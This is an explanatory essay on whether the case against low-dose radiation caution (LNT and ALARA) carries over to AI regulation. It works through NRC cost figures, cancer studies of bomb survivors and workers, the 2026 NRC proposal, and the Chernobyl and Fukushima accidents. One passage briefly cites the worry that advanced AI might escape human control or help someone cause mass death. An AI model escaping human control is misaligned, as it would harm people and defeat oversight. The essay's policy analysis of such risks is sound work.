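# Small Spread-Out Harms and Rare Catastrophes: Does the Case Against Low-Dose Radiation Caution Apply to AI?

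## What the radiation rule says and why it is compared with AI

Ionising radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, and it can damage the DNA in living cells. It comes from CT scanners, nuclear reactors, ordinary rock and space. Very large doses cause sickness and sometimes death within weeks, and people who survive large doses develop cancer more often than others do. If small doses cause any cancers, they cause too few to detect among the cancers people get anyway. The bodies that set radiation limits therefore have to assume how small doses affect risk. They assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, and that no dose is so low that the risk is zero. This is the linear no-threshold model, or LNT.

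As a formula it is short:

extra risk of fatal cancer = dose × slope

The dose is in sieverts, a unit that weights the absorbed energy by how much harm that type of radiation does to the body. Radiation protection specialists commonly use a round figure of 5 percent per sievert for the slope. American regulators often use rem instead, and 100 rem equal one sievert.

A sievert is a very large dose. When fallout from an American bomb test reached the island of Rongelap in 1954, the inhabitants received about two sieverts over three days, and many of them developed skin lesions and lost hair. Everyday doses are measured in thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts. The Rongelap figure and the everyday doses in the table below come from Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* (2025), a magazine essay by a critic of the rule. The last column shows the formula's results with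 the 5 percent slope.

| Exposure | Millisieverts | Rem | Extra risk of fatal cancer under LNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a banana | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 5 in a billion |
| One flight from New York to London | 0.04–0.08 | 0.004–0.008 | 2 to 4 in a million |
| A year of natural background, UK or US | 2–3 | 0.2–0.3 | 10 to 15 in 100,000 |
| A year of natural background, Iowa or the Dakotas | over 7 | over 0.7 | over 35 in 100,000 |
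| One CT scan | 10 | 1 | 50 in 100,000 |

In the linear no-threshold model, "linear" means that half the dose carries half the risk, and that doses add up, so ten scans over ten years carry the same risk as ten scans in one afternoon. Critics find the claim that doses add up the least believable part of the model, and Works in Progress compares it with supposing that a glass of wine a day for a hundred days does the same harm as a hundred glasses in one day. "No threshold" means that even the smallest dose carries some risk, whereas in the main rival model the body completely repairs the damage from small doses and risk begins only above some level. Hermann Muller, the geneticist who showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, said in his 1946 Nobel lecture that there was no escaping the conclusion that no threshold exists.

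The obligation to reduce doses comes from a second rule, ALARA, rather than from LNT itself. The law limits the dose that a worker or a neighbour of a plant may receive, and ALARA requires operators to keep doses below that limit and "as low as reasonably achievable". The case for doing so at low doses depends on LNT. If there were a threshold below which radiation did no harm, spending money to cut doses beneath it would bring no benefit. Under LNT, every cut reduces cancer at least slightly, so there is always another cut to consider.

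How much caution this produces depends on the word "reasonably". The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, used similar wording in 1959, when it asked for exposure as low as practicable "with due regard" to society's need for more energy. Cost was therefore a consideration from early on, but critics say regulators dropped it. In 2019, one group of critics writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that regulators often overlook the "reasonable" in ALARA and push doses as low as technology allows. Works in Progress gives an example from Wales, where the British regulator wanted changes to a proposed reactor's ventilation, partly to cut routine exposure. The manufacturer put the reduction at 0.0001 millisieverts a year, the dose listed for a banana in the table.

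### An estimate and a default

Endorsing LNT can mean two things that are easily confused. One is accepting it as a scientific estimate, the best guess on present evidence about what a small dose does to the body. A good estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The other is adopting it as a precautionary default, a cautious rule about what to assume or do until better evidence arrives. Someone who finds an unfamiliar mushroom and treats it as poisonous is following a default. She need not believe that most mushrooms are poisonous, so pointing out that they aren't is no criticism of her. One could sensibly ask, though, how much she loses by discarding a safe mushroom and whether she could easily find out more.

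LNT has served as both an estimate and a default, so it attracts two separate objections. Works in Progress mainly attacks it as an estimate and calls it possibly unscientific. *Regulation under Uncertainty*, from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, attacks it as a default. It argues that regulators deliberately overestimate the risk, which can worsen public health, and that they should choose between models by the weight of the evidence instead. A person could accept either objection without the other. For example, LNT might describe the biology poorly and still be a prudent rule if the caution had few drawbacks.

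The rule also has defenders. In a November 2025 report published by the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf object that regulators are being pressed to reconsider LNT and ALARA when nobody has a well-tested replacement. They attribute much of this pressure to AI companies, which want nuclear electricity for their data centres soon. A White House order called for the reconsideration in May 2025, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a rule in 2026. AI is therefore already involved in the radiation dispute as a customer for reactors, whether or not it resembles them.

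Outside radiation, the best-known general form of such defaults is the precautionary principle. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) gives a standard version, in which strict regulation of a new technology's release is justified when science cannot predict what the technology will do, especially if the damage could be serious or irreversible. In drug approval, for example, the developer has to show that a medicine meets safety standards before selling it, and remains responsible for it afterwards.

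### Words for different kinds of harm

Whether a cautious default makes sense seems to depend on the kind of harm it guards against, and a few terms help distinguish these kinds.

A diffuse harm consists of many small risks spread over many people, and it is visible only as a statistical total. Suppose each of a million people receives one extra millisievert. Radiation protection specialists add these doses into a collective dose of 1,000 person-sieverts, then multiply it by the slope to get 50 deaths. These are statistical deaths, which means they are expected in the population but nobody can say whose they are. Nobody could confirm the 50 by counting, either, because in a rich country about 200,000 of the million will die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would move that number by several hundred in either direction.

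Tail risk is a small chance of a loss far larger than the usual one. An insurer that pays for kitchen fires every year, for example, may once in a century have to pay for a burnt city. A loss is irreversible if nobody can undo it, however much they spend. If a lake is drained and later refilled, a fish species that lived only there is still extinct.

Expected value is the average outcome, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 50,000 people has an expected value of 50 deaths, the same as exposing a million people to a millisievert each. The two cases are equally bad by that measure, but many people feel that they are not. Much of the disagreement about radiation and AI is about whether that feeling reflects a real difference between them.

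### The argument from radiation to AI

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Most of these works concern the bomb and attempts to control it. The questions include why the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed after 1945 and whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

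Nuclear power comes up mainly in discussions of domestic regulation, where it serves as a model. Hatz describes researchers who see the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a possible blueprint, or who would have AI developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level, as reactor operators do. She finds these papers "quite optimistic".

The argument from radiation takes the same regulators as a warning. In its plainest form it goes:

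1. Regulators did not know what small doses of radiation do, and they settled the question with a cautious default.
2. The default made nuclear power much more expensive and prevented little or no harm.
3. Nobody yet knows how dangerous advanced AI will be, and some legislators and researchers want to settle that question with cautious defaults as well.
4. AI policy should therefore avoid such defaults.

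Its best-known advocate is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) lists the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress. He claims that its inventors meant it to stop the large-scale building of civilian nuclear power, which he calls "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He makes a parallel argument about AI, claiming that any slowing will lead to deaths because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else. He describes deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented as a form of murder. In Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a podcast conversation, he still argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress in AI are institutional and partly caused by regulation. By then he also sat on the White House's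 science and technology advisory council, according to CSIS, the Washington think tank that hosted the podcast.

His colleague Collin McCune gives a more practical version. McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, blames outdated regulations for making new nuclear technology nearly impossible to build in the United States, and he opposes AI safety bills such as California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act. He wants innovation to be legal unless it is clearly shown to be dangerous, with the burden of proof on regulators. This is also a default for acting under uncertainty, as firm as ALARA but in the other direction. The disagreement is therefore about which default to have, and an argument against having any default would count against McCune's too.

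Not everyone who cites the nuclear record wants so little regulation. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) contrasts nuclear energy, for which the United States set up a single agency in 1946, with electricity, which governments regulated product by product through building codes and toaster standards. The article reports that many energy analysts blame the agency and its successor for the slowdown in new American reactors, and concludes that a single AI regulator would be a mistake. It is just as critical of how lightly Congress treated internet companies in the 1990s. The American Enterprise Institute similarly recommends case-by-case rules for particular uses of AI, without mentioning radiation.

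These writers on AI criticize nuclear regulation in general, and none of them rests the case on low doses in particular. The detailed case against LNT comes from people who write about radiation, such as the Works in Progress and Mercatus writers. The two arguments are still worth considering together because the low-dose rule makes the nuclear half precise, with a formula that can be used to calculate the benefit of a given precaution.

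### The reply

Critics of the argument answer that the two risks differ in kind. An unnecessary filter on a Welsh reactor guards against a very small harm spread across many people. The main worry about advanced AI is that it might escape human control or help someone cause mass death, which are irreversible tail risks. A lesson about wasteful protection against tiny radiation doses may have little bearing on them.

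Soon after the manifesto came out, the economist John Quiggin (2023) observed that precaution suits some domains and not others. There is wide support for making drug companies show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it, but hardly anyone would ask the same of a new restaurant menu. On this view, the failure of precaution in one field is weak evidence about another until someone shows that the fields are alike in the relevant way. Several of the writers in Hatz's review claim that AI belongs with the graver cases. She reports that they often justify the nuclear comparison by the magnitude of the possible harm, since they regard nuclear weapons as the closest precedent for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. They are thinking of Hiroshima, whereas Andreessen is thinking of power stations that nobody built.

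The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) uses the reply against the advice to wait until AI's problems are clearer, which it likens to letting pollution run its course. But it also has a warning for the cautious side. In the early days of steam trains, authorities neglected the boilers, which exploded, and worried instead that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour.

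The reply is weakest on evidence. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) agreed that the technologies differ, but they argued that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable risk to humanity, while in June 2023 they saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. They still suggested regulating AI through something like the American system for approving drugs. The Spectator Australia article also depends on the lack of evidence, more heavily than its tone suggests. It objects to a moratorium on AI development "unless we give credence to apocalyptic fears", which it attributes more to science fiction than to science. It therefore offers no argument against a moratorium to someone who gives those fears some credence, even a few percent.

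Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, try to avoid the choice by holding back from overregulating AI in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This approach is attractive if the need becomes clear in time. The lesson from radiation relies on a similar assumption. It also assumes, though its advocates seldom say so, that the possible loss is bounded, that harms affect people independently, that society can correct its errors, that risk estimates are grounded in evidence, and that caution has serious downsides of its own.

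## Why caution about low radiation doses can be wasteful

Critics of the radiation rules complain that reducing very small doses costs more than it is worth. The complaint needs all five of the premises just named, which can be stated more exactly:

1. The possible loss is bounded. Even if the cautious estimate is right, the harm has a ceiling that society could survive.
2. Harms are independent. One person's cancer does not make a neighbour's more likely, so the total stays close to its average.
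3. Errors can be corrected. If regulators have allowed too much, they can tighten the rule before the damage grows large.
4. Evidence anchors the estimate. Studies of people who received higher doses limit how wrong the estimate for small doses can be.
5. Caution has costs of its own. Avoiding a dose takes money, and sometimes it costs lives elsewhere.

The harm from low doses of radiation is bounded and independent from person to person, so we can work out roughly what avoiding it is worth. If a small dose instead had a slight chance of making everyone in a country infertile, a regulator could sensibly spend a great deal to keep doses down, even if the average harm were tiny, because the loss would be unbounded and would fall on everyone at once.

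### The price of a millisievert

In the earlier example, a million people each receive one extra millisievert. Their collective dose is 100,000 person-rem in American units, and LNT predicts 50 deaths. To decide how much to spend on preventing such deaths, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a price per person-rem, set in its handbook NUREG-1530. The price is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the cancer risk per rem. The value of a statistical life is an estimate of what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, scaled up to one expected death. In the 2022 revision, the NRC used nine million dollars and a cancer risk slightly above 5 percent per sievert, and arrived at about $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars.

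At $5,200 per person-rem, avoiding the full 100,000 person-rem is worth at most $520 million under LNT, or $520 for each person exposed. Inflation since 2014 would bring the total to roughly $700 million. Better filters that prevented the whole dose would be worth buying for $100 million but not for $5 billion, even if LNT is exactly right. At $5 billion, the buyer would be paying $100 million for each death prevented and could save many more people by spending the money elsewhere.

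If there is a threshold above one millisievert, the benefit is zero and even the $100 million filters are a waste. Someone who thinks LNT and a threshold equally likely should value the filters at $260 million, half the full amount. The scientific dispute therefore affects the budget less than the choice of spending rule does. Going from certainty about LNT to even odds only halves the budget, while spending whatever technology allows instead of what the formula justifies can multiply it a hundredfold. At the NRC's price, the ventilation changes at the proposed Welsh reactor were worth about five cents a year per exposed person, so someone who accepts LNT completely could still object to paying much more.

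The calculation also relies on the million risks being independent. If the slope is right, the number of deaths will almost certainly lie between 30 and 70, and no run of bad luck could turn 50 deaths into 50,000. But an error in the slope would affect the risk estimates for all million people at once, so independence is reassuring only if the evidence limits how large that error could be.

In its 2007 recommendations (Publication 103), the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) warned against calculating cancer deaths this way, by adding up trivial doses to very large numbers of people. For example, if all eight billion people on Earth ate one banana, the formula would predict 40 deaths at the dose in the earlier table, and no conceivable study could find them. The ICRP worried that such totals look far more certain than they are. It did not claim that the doses are harmless.

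Defenders of LNT can reply that small doses from many sources add up for the person who receives them all, so a regulator who ignores each source may miss a substantial total. This is a fair point, but it supports limiting each person's yearly dose more than it supports estimating a death toll. One millisievert is also more than trivial in the ICRP's sense. It is the most that American licensees may add to a member of the public's dose in a year, and about a hundred times the level that radiation specialists usually call trivial. The figure of 50 deaths is reasonable for planning, but not as a forecast.

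### What studies of survivors and workers found

The slope comes mostly from data on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Since 1950, researchers on the Life Span Study have followed about 120,000 people, most of whom were in one of the two cities when the bomb fell. They estimated each survivor's dose from where the person was and what shielded them, then compared cancer deaths among people who received larger doses with those among people farther away who received almost nothing.

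Ozasa and colleagues (2012) analysed 86,611 survivors with estimated doses. By the end of 2003, 50,620 of them had died, 10,929 from solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia and other blood cancers. For someone exposed at 30 who had reached 70, the death rate from solid cancer rose by about 42 percent per gray. (A gray measures absorbed energy, and one gray of gamma rays counts as one sievert.) The best-fitting estimate of a threshold dose was zero. The lowest dose range with a statistically clear effect was zero to 0.2 gray, or 200 milligray.

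Survivors received nearly all of their dose at once, whereas nuclear workers receive theirs over a career. Cells may repair damage better when it builds up slowly, so specialists usually divide the risk per unit of dose estimated from survivors by a correction factor. The round figure of 5 percent per sievert already includes a factor of two. The right factor is uncertain, as the NRC acknowledges, and depends on scientific judgement.

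The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) allows a check on the correction because its subjects received their doses slowly. The researchers linked the dose records of 309,932 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States to their death records. Richardson and colleagues (2023) reported that 28,089 of the workers had died of solid cancer and that the death rate from solid cancer rose by 52 percent per gray, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 27 to 77 percent. Spreading the dose over years seems to have given little protection. Below 100 milligray, the increase was roughly twice as steep, at 112 percent per gray, with a wider interval of 45 to 180 percent. Workers with higher doses might also have smoked more, which could have explained the increase, but excluding lung cancer changed the result only modestly.

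If a fifth of the million people in the example would die of solid cancer anyway, a rise of 52 percent per gray means about ten extra deaths per hundred people per sievert, twice the standard slope. By this crude conversion, one millisievert each would cause about 100 deaths instead of 50. The steeper slope from the workers with low doses would give a little over 200, and a threshold above one millisievert would give none.

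Critics who call LNT an exaggeration tend to mention only the lower end of that range, but the worker data suggest that LNT with the usual slope could underestimate the risk. Still, a few hundred deaths over the lifetimes of a million people would be a serious but bounded loss, which a society can survive and weigh against other causes of death.

A larger study would be unlikely to settle what happens at one millisievert. Suppose researchers compared an exposed group with an unexposed group of the same size, and wanted the excess to be twice as large as the difference that chance typically produces. If LNT is right, they would need groups of these sizes:

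| Dose to each person | Extra deaths per million under LNT | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 millisieverts | 5,000 | About 50,000 |
| 10 millisieverts | 500 | About 5 million |
| 1 millisievert | 50 | About 500 million |

A study needs a hundred times as many people to detect the harm from a dose one-tenth as large. Even with 500 million people in each group, researchers would be trying to distinguish a cancer death rate of 20 percent from one of 20.005 percent. A tiny difference in smoking between the groups would outweigh that gap. In a passage that the NRC quotes, the ICRP says that chance and small biases increasingly obscure the evidence below about 100 milligray.

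A failure to find harm at one millisievert is no evidence for a threshold, since LNT predicts the same failure. But it does help limit how large the harm could be. If a millisievert killed 5,000 people in a million, a hundred times the LNT figure, a study as large as INWORKS would almost certainly have detected it. The range of possible slopes is wide by scientific standards but fairly narrow for the purpose of deciding whether to spend $5 billion.

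### The American proposal of 2026

In May 2025, the White House issued Executive Order 14300, which called for a second look at LNT and ALARA and told the NRC to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which an operator would have little more to do. The order's larger aim was to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The commission published its proposal in July 2026, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) judged that it would be the most significant revision of the radiation standards since 1991.

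In its proposal, the NRC keeps the linear model. It concedes that DNA repair and other cell responses complicate that model, but finds no alternative that has enough scientific support and is ready for use in regulation. It also rejects a safe threshold as a basis for the limits, partly because a 2020 analysis concluded that any threshold would be no higher than one rem (ten millisieverts). The limit for workers is five rem a year, so a threshold of that size would not show that the existing limit is harmless. Such a threshold could still matter for the public, whose doses from nuclear plants are well below one rem.

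The NRC mainly criticizes ALARA, arguing that the test of reasonableness has gradually become an expectation that operators will use any available means to reduce a dose, with no sensible stopping point. It reports that American licensees differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that their benchmarks are generally well above the price in NUREG-1530. This is the kind of waste shown in the worked example, and it would be waste even if LNT were exactly right. As recently as 2021, the commission denied three petitions against LNT, explaining that ALARA required only reasonable measures. It says that this is still what ALARA requires, but that practice has not kept to it.

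In place of ALARA, the NRC proposes a "graded approach", under which precautions increase as expected doses pass set levels. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), in the American Nuclear Society's magazine Nuclear News, describes the NRC's example. Expected doses above 100 millirem (1 millisievert) a year might trigger training, those above 500 millirem (5 millisieverts) individual dose monitoring, and those above five rem (50 millisieverts) special permission. A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the five-year average stayed below the limit.

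For radioactive releases into air and water, the dose at which a plant operator has to consider corrective action would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year. The NRC estimates that 70 years at 25 millirem would cause 0.09 fatal cancers per 100 people, compared with 0.04 at 10 millirem. That is five more deaths among every 10,000 people who received the full amount all their lives, and people near American plants usually receive far less. The estimate relies on LNT, so the commission is using LNT to show that relaxing the rule would do little harm.

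The NRC expects relaxing the rule to save industry about $9.53 million a year, and to save itself and the state regulators less than a million more. American reactors cost more than $20 billion a year to run, so the industry would save less than 0.05% of that, even if reactors received the entire amount. At the commission's own dollar value per person-rem, $9.53 million is equivalent to about 1,800 person-rem, or roughly one statistical death a year. If relaxing the rule raised the nation's collective dose by more than that, it would be a net loss. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings are "quite small" and could vanish if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses.

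This figure is a poor guide to what ALARA has cost, because existing plants have already paid for their shielding and the proposal lets them keep their current programmes. In *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, McDermott (2026) reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected no major changes in the existing fleet but thought that companies building new, smaller reactors could move faster. The commission also lists some costs and benefits that it could not quantify. Its estimate is good evidence that removing ALARA will do little to reduce costs at existing plants, but weak evidence about future ones.

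The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, has defended the existing standard. Its director of nuclear power safety, the physicist Edwin Lyman, said in a 2025 interview that the scientific evidence has only shown low-level exposure to be more dangerous than people knew decades ago. The local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert reposted the interview in *DOE memo on ALARA*. On the same page, the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute complains that ALARA often pushes doses to a twenty-fifth of what other regulations already treat as safe.

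The history of the worker limit supports Lyman. By 1990 new analyses of the bomb survivors had raised the ICRP's estimate of cancer risk several times over, and the ICRP cut its recommended limit from five rem a year to an average of two. The NRC kept its limit at five, and in 2012 it rejected a staff recommendation to prepare a reduction. A worker who received five rem every year for 40 years would accumulate two sieverts, for which the formula gives a 10 percent extra risk of fatal cancer. The limit alone would permit that dose, and ALARA is one reason hardly any American worker has come near it. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, supports moving to a graded approach, but she told Nuclear News that she could not see how the NRC can extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure.

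Some of the dispute arises because people use "low dose" for two quite different situations. Someone who lives near a plant receives a fraction of a millisievert, and spending heavily to reduce that further is hard to justify under any of the models. A worker who receives tens of millisieverts a year can accumulate a dose in the range where researchers have measured extra cancers, so the criticism of low-dose caution is much weaker in that case.

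The proposal also gives some idea of how easily regulators can correct a mistake about radiation. If the higher level for releases proves unwise, a later commission can lower it again. Suppose that takes ten years, and people near a plant receive the full extra 15 millirem every year. They would accumulate 1.5 millisieverts, which under LNT means 75 deaths per million people. Nobody could undo their exposure, and cancers might appear decades later, but the dose would build up slowly enough to leave time for a change of policy.

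Correcting excessive caution has taken longer. The last major revision of the standards was in 1991, and the NRC took six years to refuse the petitions of 2015. According to the NRC, the executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for final rules, and an earlier NRC schedule gave that date for the radiation rule. In August Nieh (2026) refused Senator Patty Murray's request for a longer comment period. By September the radiation rule's expected date had slipped to 17 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The commission published a final rule on licensing hearings on 3 November, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), but no final radiation rule had appeared by early December. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, McDermott reported.

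### Deaths from the power that replaced nuclear

The critics' most serious charge is that excessive caution kills people. If radiation rules make reactors too expensive, utilities burn more coal and gas, and the pollution causes heart and lung disease. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated in *The Lancet* that air pollution from coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. Their estimates were about three for gas and well under one for nuclear power.

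A large reactor generates about eight terawatt-hours a year. On these figures, replacing it with coal would kill about 200 people a year, and replacing it with gas would kill a little over 20. Three months of the coal power would kill as many people as LNT predicts would die if a million people each received a millisievert. Cleaner modern coal plants would do less damage than the European average of that time.

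The 200 coal deaths are statistical too. Epidemiologists usually calculate them much as radiation specialists do, with a roughly straight line from exposure to risk and often no threshold. A critic who dismisses the 50 radiation deaths as a product of multiplication still has a good reason to accept the coal estimate. It requires much less extrapolation, because researchers have detected the effects of fine particles at concentrations that people ordinarily breathe.

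This harm also occurs when countries close reactors. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) compared Germany's nuclear phase-out with a simulation in which the country kept its plants. They estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009.

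LNT explains only a small part of such losses. Germany sped up its reactor closures after the Fukushima accident because its politicians and voters feared another accident. In the United States, utilities cancelled about a hundred reactor orders, many of them in the 1970s, when electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and borrowing became expensive. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that "soft" factors, such as supervising labour, accounted for more than half of the rise in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Even that part has little to do with routine low doses, because containment buildings are mainly for accidents.

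By a rough calculation, if the United States had built another hundred large reactors, they would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year by displacing coal at the European death rate, or about 2,200 by displacing gas. If low-dose rules were responsible for 1 percent of the failure to build them, the rules would account for between 22 and 200 deaths a year. At 10 percent, they would account for between 220 and 2,000. The cost studies do not isolate this share, but 10 percent looks high given that the NRC expects removing ALARA to save industry less than $10 million a year.

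The benefit of the caution is also small. American reactor workers together received more than 50,000 person-rem a year in the early 1980s and now receive fewer than 10,000. Under LNT, that reduction prevents a little over 20 deaths a year, and ALARA accounts for only part of it, since better equipment and shorter shutdowns also reduced doses. Low-dose caution therefore probably causes more deaths than it prevents if it has stopped even a few percent of the missing reactors from being built. If it has stopped 1 percent, and gas plants replaced them, it causes about as many deaths as it prevents.

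LNT might deserve more blame if it has made people afraid of nuclear power. The NRC says the model has caused confusion because people commonly take it to mean that even the lowest dose raises the risk of cancer. Some voters may have opposed reactors because they heard that no dose is safe, but many others were thinking of bombs or a reactor out of control. Changing the rule for routine doses would do little to reassure them.

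## Reactor accidents, the catastrophic side of nuclear power

Rules about routine doses have always been only one part of nuclear safety. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, published standards for radiation exposure in January 1957. That same year, Congress established the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose members review whether reactors are safe against accidents. Filters and shielding reduce doses during normal operation, whereas emergency pumps and containment buildings matter only if something goes badly wrong. Overspending on filters is therefore not evidence of overspending on pumps. A nuclear lesson about AI catastrophes should come from how regulators have treated protection against accidents.

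### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Early reactor designers imagined the worst accident they found credible, the "design-basis accident", and built the plant to withstand it. They could not say how likely a worse accident was, because too few reactors had run for too few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of a book by the NRC's official historian, Thomas Wellock, describes how the commission asked the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen to calculate the odds. Engineers now call his method probabilistic risk assessment.

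Analysts start with an initiating event, something that upsets normal operation, such as losing power from the grid. They then draw an event tree, which branches at each point where a safety system could either work or fail. Some paths through the tree end with the reactor safely shut down, and others end in core damage, when the fuel overheats and starts to melt. To find the frequency of a path, analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each failure along the way. These invented figures show the arithmetic for one path:

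| Step | Question | Chance | Frequency so far, per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | How often does the plant lose grid power? | – | Once in 30 years |
| Event tree | Do both emergency generators fail? | 1 in 900 | Once in 27,000 years |
| Core damage | Does the crew fail to restore power in time? | 1 in 10 | Once in 270,000 years |
| Release | Does the containment building leak badly? | 1 in 10 | Once in 2.7 million years |

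Last, analysts use weather and population data to estimate the radiation dose each group of people downwind would receive. They estimate prompt deaths from very large doses, then use LNT to estimate later cancers. In a full assessment, they repeat this for thousands of paths and add up the results.

The weak point in the table is the 1 in 900, which comes from assuming that each generator fails one time in 30 and that the two fail independently. A flood that disabled one generator would probably disable the other. If such a flood came once in 1,000 years and also cut the grid connection, and the crew again failed one time in ten, the core would melt once in 10,000 years. That is 27 times as often as in the table, from a single cause that the calculation left out.

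Real accidents have followed this pattern. In March 1975 an electrician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to some foam rubber. The fire burned through cables that controlled many safety systems. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's grid power, and the 14-metre tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators less than an hour later. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plant's owner had considered and rejected higher sea walls, partly because it feared visible safety work would make nuclear power look untrustworthy.

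Rasmussen's final 1975 report put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, after fewer than 500 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. By his estimate, the chance of a melt by then was about one in 40. One accident couldn't prove the estimate wrong, but it gave regulators good reason to doubt it.

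In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals for nuclear plants. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes. At the death rates of the time, these limits were about one prompt death a year for every two million people living nearby and one cancer death a year for every 500,000. Under the goals, the risk to society should also be "comparable to or less than" that of competing ways to generate electricity. Critics of low-dose caution want regulators to make this comparison with coal and gas.

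The NRC also uses a benchmark for core damage of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. If every American reactor only just met it, one would suffer core damage about once a century. The benchmark began with a lower status than the safety goals. The NRC (2000) acknowledged that those goals concern life and health and do not directly address preventing core damage. The reactor safeguards committee had recommended in 1998 that the benchmark become a fundamental goal. The difference matters because an accident can be disastrous without killing many people nearby. If 160,000 people had to leave their homes but nobody received a large dose, the accident would hardly count against either of the numerical objectives.

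### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986 had no full containment building. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, 28 of them from radiation sickness. By 2005 about 15 people had died of thyroid cancer after exposure in childhood, often through contaminated milk. At Fukushima, three reactors melted down and nobody died of radiation sickness, though the Japanese government has since attributed one worker's fatal lung cancer to his exposure.

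Any other cancer deaths are projections. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. Cardis and colleagues (2006) projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065 (range 6,700 to 38,000). The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimated in 1988 that Chernobyl would give the world a collective dose of about 600,000 person-sieverts, which means about 30,000 deaths at a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert. For Fukushima, Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012) projected 130 cancer deaths (range 15 to 1,100).

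Most of these projected deaths come from small doses to very many people. The European estimate covers about 570 million people who received roughly half a millisievert each, as much as they get from natural sources in two or three months. This adds up to 285,000 person-sieverts, which implies about 14,000 deaths, close to what Cardis and colleagues found with a much more detailed model. A threshold of a few millisieverts would remove nearly all the deaths outside the most contaminated regions. A threshold of 100 millisieverts would leave perhaps hundreds of deaths, mostly among cleanup workers.

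The catastrophe's estimated death toll therefore depends mainly on LNT. A critic who rejects LNT for filters should also reject it for Chernobyl, and conclude that preventing meltdowns saves fewer lives than regulators assume. A defender who cites 30,000 deaths is adding up tiny individual risks, which the ICRP warned against doing. In 2008 the UN committee declined to project a death toll for people with low doses because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable.

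Even if Chernobyl's death toll is 30,000, nuclear power is less deadly than coal or gas. The world's reactors generate about 2,600 terawatt-hours a year. At the European death rates that Markandya and Wilkinson estimated, generating that electricity from coal would kill about 65,000 people a year, and from gas about 8,000. Nuclear power would need a Chernobyl about every four years to be as deadly as gas, and it has had one in about 70 years.

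These accidents did much harm to people beyond deaths from radiation. The Soviet authorities and their successors moved about 350,000 people away from the land around Chernobyl, and about 160,000 left their homes around Fukushima. Whole towns lost their homes, jobs and neighbours at once and from the same cause, so the harm was correlated, unlike cancers from routine doses.

The Fukushima evacuation also killed people. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) cited at least 573 deaths from it, and Fukushima prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster, many of them among old people whose care was disrupted when they moved. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson estimated that evacuating prevented at most 245 deaths from radiation, so in hindsight it probably killed more people than it saved.

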